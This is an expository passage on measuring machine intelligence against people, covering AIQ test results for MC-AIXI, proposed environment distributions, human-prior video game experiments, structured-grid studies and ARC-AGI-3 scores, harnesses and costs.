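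He also ran MC-AIXI with 840 combinations of settings, which had a large effect on its score. The table shows averages for 100,000 steps.

| Settings of MC-AIXI | Number of combinations | Average AIQ |
|---|---|---|
| All combinations | 840 | 47.5 |
| Plans one step ahead | 168 | 39.8 |
| Plans two to five steps ahead | 672 | 49.5 |
| Plans two to five steps ahead, explores less over time, uses 8 bits of history | 192 | 51.9 |
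| Plans one step ahead, keeps exploring equally often, uses 16 or 32 bits of history | 16 | 26.8 |

The 25-point gap between the last two rows comes entirely from the settings. With only 1,000 steps per environment, the average over all 840 combinations was about 35.

In the original study, Legg and Veness found that the number of available actions made no important difference, apart from slowing down learning. But in Vadinský's tests, more actions lowered the score of every agent except Freq and changed the ranking. MC-AIXI's score fell especially sharply. He suggests that the settings may have been too closely suited to the standard version, which has five possible actions.

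*Towards General Evaluation of Intelligent Systems* (Vadinský, 2018) describes the AIQ test as reliable but notes that its results depend on the reference machine. The differences between agents were also small, which may mean that the environments are too simple. *An Overview of Approaches Evaluating Intelligence of Artificial Systems* (Vadinský, 2018) still calls AIQ the most suitable practical test of machine intelligence then available. *Towards Evaluating Policy Optimisation Agents Using Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient Test* (Vadinský and Zeman, 2024) added two agents that learn with neural networks. With enough training, their highest scores were comparable to those of Q-learning, but the differences were large after short training.

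None of these studies reports an AIQ score for people. The closest evidence comes from Legg and Veness, who looked through some of the programs themselves. They found those with fewer than five symbols not very interesting and many of those with 30 symbols "quite incomprehensible". Almost 40% of the programs had ten symbols or fewer, so people might do well in a large share of the environments and badly in the rest.

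Testing people properly would take a long time. At four seconds per step, one person would need about 111 hours to play 1,000 steps in each of 100 environments, or 100,000 steps in a single environment.

### An AIXI approximation against people

None of these experiments gave people and an approximation to AIXI the same interactive test. Insa-Cabrera and colleagues mentioned Monte Carlo AIXI as a candidate for later experiments. In *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Aslanides et al. compared AIXI and related agents with one another on small grids. Newer tests based on complexity evaluate large AI models instead. One of them, *SuperARC* by Hernández-Espinosa, Ozelim and colleagues, was built to avoid questions designed around people.

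The AIQ results give no reason to expect MC-AIXI to beat people at the exercises they played, even though people did about as well as Q-learning in 2011 and MC-AIXI scored higher than Q-learning on the AIQ test. MC-AIXI came first with 100,000 steps per environment but lost its lead on shorter runs, and the longest exercise that people played had 80 steps. The two tests also used different environments.

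No person without additional information can have a higher expected score than an ideal agent that plans perfectly and whose prior gives each BF program exactly the probability that the AIQ test gives it. A computer could in principle approximate this agent to any accuracy, because every program in the test responds within 1,000 computing steps. But this is impractical, since there are about 10¹⁹ possible programs of 20 instructions, and the agent would have to consider longer ones too.

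In the game with Good and Evil, the ideal agent's result would depend on what it knew at the start. Suppose it knew the rules and the map, and only had to find a hidden list of nine actions with four choices for each. There are 2¹⁸ such lists, so its total loss in learning to predict Good's moves would be at most 18 bits. If every move revealed which action Good had taken, the agent would know the whole list after nine steps and could use it for the other 71. It would probably average much more than the 0.237 that people did.

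A newly started AIXI would also have to discover the rules. If these took 500 bits to describe on its reference machine (an invented figure), the limit on its losses would be 518 bits, too high to guarantee anything useful within 80 steps. The people had read instructions before they played, so a fair comparison would have to give AIXI similar preparation. One way, which Legg and Veness mention, is to let agents train on sample environments before the test.

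## Results in games and puzzles designed for people

People did no better than Q-learning in a 2011 experiment, and Insa-Cabrera and colleagues attributed this mainly to the distribution of environments. Around the same time, several researchers proposed distributions closer to the situations that people and animals face. The experiments described here did not include approximations to AIXI, so the evidence on such environments comes from other learning programs.

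### Proposals to replace the universal distribution

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel left the choice of environments open. In 2010 he defined *pragmatic general intelligence* relative to whatever environments and goals someone cares about. In simplified form, the score of an agent π is

$$\Pi(\pi)=\sum_{\mu,\,g}\nu(\mu)\,\gamma(g,\mu)\,V^{\pi}_{\mu,g},$$

where ν(μ) is the weight of environment μ, γ(g, μ) is the weight of goal g in that environment, and V is how well the agent achieves the goal there. Someone who wants a household robot can put most of the weight on kitchens. The top score then goes to an agent that plans with those weights, and the standard AIXI could score below a person who knows kitchens.

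Hernández-Orallo, Dowe and three colleagues proposed the *Darwin-Wallace distribution* in 2011. They objected that for many reference machines, a universal distribution almost never produces an environment that contains other agents. Their alternative imitates evolution: agents share environments, and those that do well are more likely to appear in later ones, so the competition becomes harder. Nobody can compute this distribution, so they suggested a practical substitute in which agents that pass a test at one level become the other players at the next. Such a test would reward predicting rivals and working with partners. People have plenty of practice at both, though that practice might mislead them if the other players did not behave like people.

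*Measuring Intelligence through Games* (Schaul, Togelius and Schmidhuber, 2011) keeps the form of Legg and Hutter's measure but restricts the environments to games. It defines a game as a system of rules with a measurable outcome that the player's actions can affect. The proposed test would draw games at random from a game description language, and games would be more likely to be drawn if they had short descriptions or ran fast. The language largely determines whom the test favours. If "board" and "enemy" are single words in it, games with boards and enemies have short descriptions and are drawn more often.

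They also give each player a fixed amount of time. They reject dividing a player's reward by the time it uses, because a very fast player could then win by acting at random. For example, a player that averages 0.01 points over 1,000 random rounds per second would beat one that earns a full point from one careful round per second.

Their test begins with an unscored learning phase. The player decides when to move on to the scored evaluation phase and cannot go back. This removes much of the advantage of a good prior. If one player needs 5 rounds to learn a game and another needs 20, both can get full marks when there is time for 100. With time for only 10, the faster learner still wins.

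The most recent proposal comes from *AI GAMESTORE* (Ying, Truong and colleagues, including Hernández-Orallo, 2026), which defines the "Multiverse of Human Games" as all the games that people could design for other people to enjoy, each weighted by how likely people are to create and spread it. Universal distributions, by contrast, give most of their weight to games that nobody would build or want to play. The proposal favours people by design, because a game that hardly anyone can learn does not spread, but machines can still beat people at such games, as they do at chess.

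### A video game without its familiar objects

If people's advantage comes from what they already know, it should shrink when that knowledge no longer applies. In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) tested this by changing how a game looked while keeping its structure the same. The player moves a figure over platforms and ladders, picks up a key and takes it to a door, while avoiding spikes and enemies. The researchers asked participants to finish as quickly as possible with the arrow keys, but did not tell them the goal. A different group of 120 people played each version.

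| Version of the game | Average time (minutes) | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Ladders need an unusual sequence of keys | 3.6 | 6 |
| Plain coloured blocks replace the objects | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| The background resembles platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| Objects look misleading, such as coins in place of enemies | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| Confusing background, and no two platforms or ladders look alike | 7.6 | 14.8 |
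| Plain blocks among many identical-looking decoys | 7.7 | 20.2 |
| All visual cues about objects hidden | 20 | 40 |

In the original game, nearly everyone went to the key before the door. When both were plain blocks, only 42 of the 120 players reached the key first. With all the visual cues hidden, people took 11 times as long as in the original and moved around almost at random. Many gave up, even though the researchers raised the payment from $1 to $2.25, so the game may have been harder than the average time suggests.

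The learning program, a reinforcement learner with a built-in form of curiosity, played a smaller game because the full one was too hard for it. In the smaller game's original version, 40 people needed about 3,000 key inputs on average, and another 40 needed about 6,500 after the researchers redrew the graphics. The program needed about 4 million for each version. In further tests, hiding the meaning of objects, the objects themselves or the look of the platforms made no significant difference to the program. Its averages cover only five successful runs per version, so the experiment could have missed a small effect.

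One change did affect the program, which needed nearly twice as many inputs when things that worked alike no longer looked alike. Dubey and colleagues attribute this to its convolutional neural network, a design that treats a visual pattern the same way wherever it appears on the screen. So the program had prior assumptions too, built in by its designers.

Without the visual cues, people still needed far fewer inputs than the program. At the rate people pressed keys in the small game, 20 minutes is roughly 60,000 inputs, under 2% of the program's 4 million, even though people were playing the larger game. They still knew about gravity and arrow keys. Turning the game on its side or reversing the controls raised the average time to only about 3 minutes. But when the researchers hid the visual cues, reversed gravity and shuffled the keys all at once, they themselves struggled to finish the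 game, despite having played an earlier version hundreds of times.

People's expectations can also reduce the reward they collect. In another small game, a robot and a princess were visible, and other rewards were hidden in the empty space. All 30 human players assumed that the princess was the goal and went straight to her, which ended the game. A program that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward. Legg and Hutter's defense of the player who said "yes" to the thirteenth banknote could apply here too, since going to the princess was sensible given what the players knew.

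### Grids made by rules and grids with the same statistics

In *Meta-Learning of Structured Task Distributions in Humans and Machines*, Kumar, Dasgupta and colleagues (2020) changed the kind of pattern in the environment, whereas Dubey and colleagues changed its appearance. The player sees a 7 × 7 grid of white tiles with one red tile already visible. Clicking a white tile turns it red or blue, and the aim is to find all the red tiles while uncovering as few blue ones as possible.

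Simple rules generated half of the grids. In these grids, the red tiles form a chain, a tree or a loop, which grows in steps from the first red tile and has a probability of 1/2 of stopping after each step. A chain grows in both directions along one row or column.

The other grids have similar statistics but do not come from the rules. To make them, the researchers trained a small neural network to predict the colour of any tile from the other 48 tiles of a rule-made grid. They then started with random grids and redrew each tile 20 times using the network's predictions. The two kinds of grid did not differ significantly in the balance of red and blue tiles or in how often tiles matched their neighbours.

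Fifty people took part, 25 for each kind of grid, and each person played 24 grids without practice. The agents were small neural networks with a memory, and the researchers trained separate ones for each kind of grid on a million games.

People did better on the rule-made grids, where they uncovered fewer blue tiles, while the agents did better on the grids without rules. The basic agent did worse than people on both kinds. The researchers then changed the agent's built-in assumptions by replacing one of its layers with a convolutional one, which made it easier to learn that nearby tiles are related. The changed agent beat people on the grids without rules but still lost to them on the rule-made ones (p < 0.0001 for both differences).

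The players' choices suggest a reason for this difference. In the example that Kumar and colleagues describe, once people had recognised a chain, they followed its direction without mistakes, while the agents still tried tiles beside it. People also found red tiles more often in the second half of a grid generated by a rule than in the first, but the agents did not.

*Disentangling Abstraction from Statistical Pattern Matching in Human and Machine Learning* (2022) extended the experiment to eight kinds of pattern, including symmetry, copies and zigzags. People again did better on these patterns than on grids with matching statistics, and this difference was typically larger for people than for the agent.

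Both studies used small networks that did not search for short programs. A universal learner would probably share people's preference for the rule-made grids, because a program can generate them from the rules alone, whereas the other grids require thousands of network weights or the procedure that produced them. An ideal agent that knew the rules would also have little left to learn. Away from the edges, the shortest chain has a probability of 1/3 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/12 once the first red tile is visible, if rows and columns are equally likely, so identifying it takes about 3.6 bits. The human advantage over these agents therefore does not show that people would outperform universal induction.

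### A hundred popular games

Ying and colleagues took a first step towards sampling from their Multiverse of Human Games. They started with about 7,500 popular games from Apple's App Store and the PC game store Steam, and kept those with high ratings and at least 10,000 reviews. A language model then selected games that a person could play reasonably within a few minutes and without much specialised knowledge, which excluded poker. Another language model wrote simplified versions of 100 of these games, which people tested and corrected.

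The researchers recruited 106 people, who each played ten of the games for two minutes per game, so each game had about 11 players. Seven AI models that can process images played every game three times, also for two minutes of game time. The models were too slow to react in real time, so the game paused after every second of play while the model chose its next actions. The models could keep written notes.

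The researchers scaled the scores in each game so that the median human score was 100, raised any model score below 1 to 1, and then took the geometric mean over all the games. The best model scored 8.5, and the top six did not differ significantly. These six included GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which newer models have since replaced. The models took 12 to 18 times as long as people, including the pauses.

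The models made almost no progress in 30 to 40 of the games and reached 10% to 30% of the human median in most of the others. The overall score of 8.5 is not their typical result, because it is a geometric mean, which very low scores pull down sharply. A model that scored 1 in 35 games and 25 in the other 65 would get a geometric mean of about 8.1 but an ordinary average of 16.6.

The models did worst in games that required memory, planning or working out how the game's world behaves. The results were similar in puzzles and turn-based games, so slow reactions do not explain most of the gap. Familiarity may explain some of it, because many people have played casual games like these for years, and two minutes is little time to make up for missing experience.

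### How ARC-AGI-3 works

The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, tried to remove this kind of familiarity while keeping the assumptions he thinks people are born with. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes its benchmark of 135 small games, 110 of them private. The player sees a 64 × 64 grid of coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. Nobody explains the controls, the rules or the goal.

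The games rely only on Core Knowledge. The Foundation counts simple physics and geometry, such as bouncing and symmetry, as part of this. The games contain no letters, numbers, pictures of real things or conventions such as green for "go". The designers also tried to avoid similarities with existing video games.

The designers used program length to check whether the games differed enough from one another. Two games were probably too similar if a single program could solve both and was at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined. The designers therefore used an idea close to Kolmogorov complexity to vary the games, but they chose the games' content to suit people.

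The Foundation says that people can solve 100% of the environments, meaning that at least two of the ten members of the public who tried each game completed it on first contact. It considered only games that met this standard. Many games had six or more successful players, but an individual might fail several. Across development, 486 people tried 414 candidate games. Selecting games that people can solve gives people an advantage.

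The score depends on how many actions the player needs. For each level, the Foundation ranks the people who completed it by their number of actions and takes roughly the median as the human baseline, h. People who failed the level do not affect the baseline. If a program completes the level in a actions, its score for that level is

$$S=\min\left(1.15,\ \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^{2}\right).$$

*VISTA* (2026), which tests another system on the benchmark, gives the formula in this form, which matches the Foundation's stated maximum of 115%. A program that needs twice as many actions as the baseline scores 25%. Official runs stop at five times the baseline, where a program would score 4%.

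Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the weights are 1 to 5, so a program that completes the first three at the baseline and then gets stuck scores (1 + 2 + 3)/15, or 40%. The score for a game cannot exceed the weighted share of levels completed, so speed on easy levels cannot make up for failing hard ones.

Like the universal intelligence measure, ARC-AGI-3 doesn't count computation between actions, but its environments are much closer to those that Chollet recommends.

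### From 0.5% to 99.9% in six months

When the Foundation launched the benchmark in March 2026, the best frontier model scored 0.50%, according to scores the Foundation revised in April. The best score then rose quickly, as the table shows.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Official standard test | Test with the maker's own context management |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | |
| By July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 38.3%, reported by OpenAI |
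| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |

The last two columns differ in the *harness*, the software that passes the game to the model and the model's actions back to the game. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains both versions. In the standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The other harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between actions and condenses older parts of a long game.

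The harness made more difference than the amount of reasoning. Astra scored 96.7% in OpenAI's preferred harness with reasoning set to "none", 34 points more than in the standard harness with maximum reasoning. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* also warns against comparing Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, because the models played under different conditions.

OpenAI had argued for its own settings in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), which describes a roughly threefold gain. Going from 7.8% to 38.3% would be a nearly fivefold gain, so those two figures may come from different sets of games. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet accepts general-purpose settings available to every customer, as long as the settings and costs are clear, but rejects software made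 specially for the benchmark.

OpenAI's harness is arguably closer to the conditions people played under, since they did not need written notes to remember their last move. In that harness, Astra at its maximum setting used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The Foundation had expected people to keep using fewer actions than programs even after programs learned to finish the games.

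The comparison is less favorable to Astra when it includes the cost of computation. Astra's run at 99.9% cost $18,817 for 55 private games, or about $342 per game, and its best run in the standard harness cost about $475 per game. People received about $13 per game they attempted, before bonuses. The Foundation estimates that the electricity equivalent of a person's brain activity would cost less than a tenth of a cent per game.

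Some of the improvement may also come from practice on similar games. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* points out that Anthropic developed Claude Opus 5 after the benchmark's format became public. On Witness, a private set of puzzle games, Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor than on ARC-AGI-3, and it scored below the older model in one game that combined rules in an unfamiliar way. This pattern is consistent with training on similar games but doesn't prove it. Such training would have given the model some of the advantage that human players get from experience.

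ARC Prize does not claim that Astra has general intelligence. It notes that the games have fixed rules, no element of chance, clear endings and a narrow format, unlike most situations people deal with.

### What a universal agent would face in these games

The models in the table are not universal induction agents, so their results do not show what AIXI would score. They were trained on large amounts of material that people produced, so they started with knowledge of human concepts and probably of many games. The rise in their scores from 0.5% to 99.9% shows how much prior knowledge, memory and computation can change a comparison in environments chosen for people.

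Some of the systems use a method that resembles AIXI's. Retrodict, a language model agent listed on ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*, acts on its proposed rules only if they reproduce everything recorded so far. AIXI excludes programs that fail the same test. Another entry, Tycho, builds a program that models the game and tries to prove that program wrong. Its developers report a score of 100% on the 25 public games, but these are easier than the private games, and ARC Prize does not accept results on the public games as evidence of progress. When ARC Prize let Astra run code, it also wrote game simulators and checked them against what it saw. In all these systems, a trained model suggests the hypotheses, while AIXI considers every program from the start.

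A newly started AIXI could receive up to 16,384 bits of information from each screen, which has 4,096 cells with 16 possible colours each. If a whole game took 20,000 bits to describe (an invented figure), AIXI could lose most of those bits predicting the first screen and then need only a few actions to learn the rest, or it could lose a few bits on each of thousands of later screens. The limit on its total loss allows both, so we can't use that limit to determine whether AIXI would match a human baseline of, say, 50 actions.

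AIXI would also need a reward to pursue. If completing a level were the only source of reward, AIXI would have to rely on its prior to guess the goal until it first completed a level. People can look at the screen and guess what goal another person would have chosen. AIXI could make similar guesses if it had first received the same training data as Astra.
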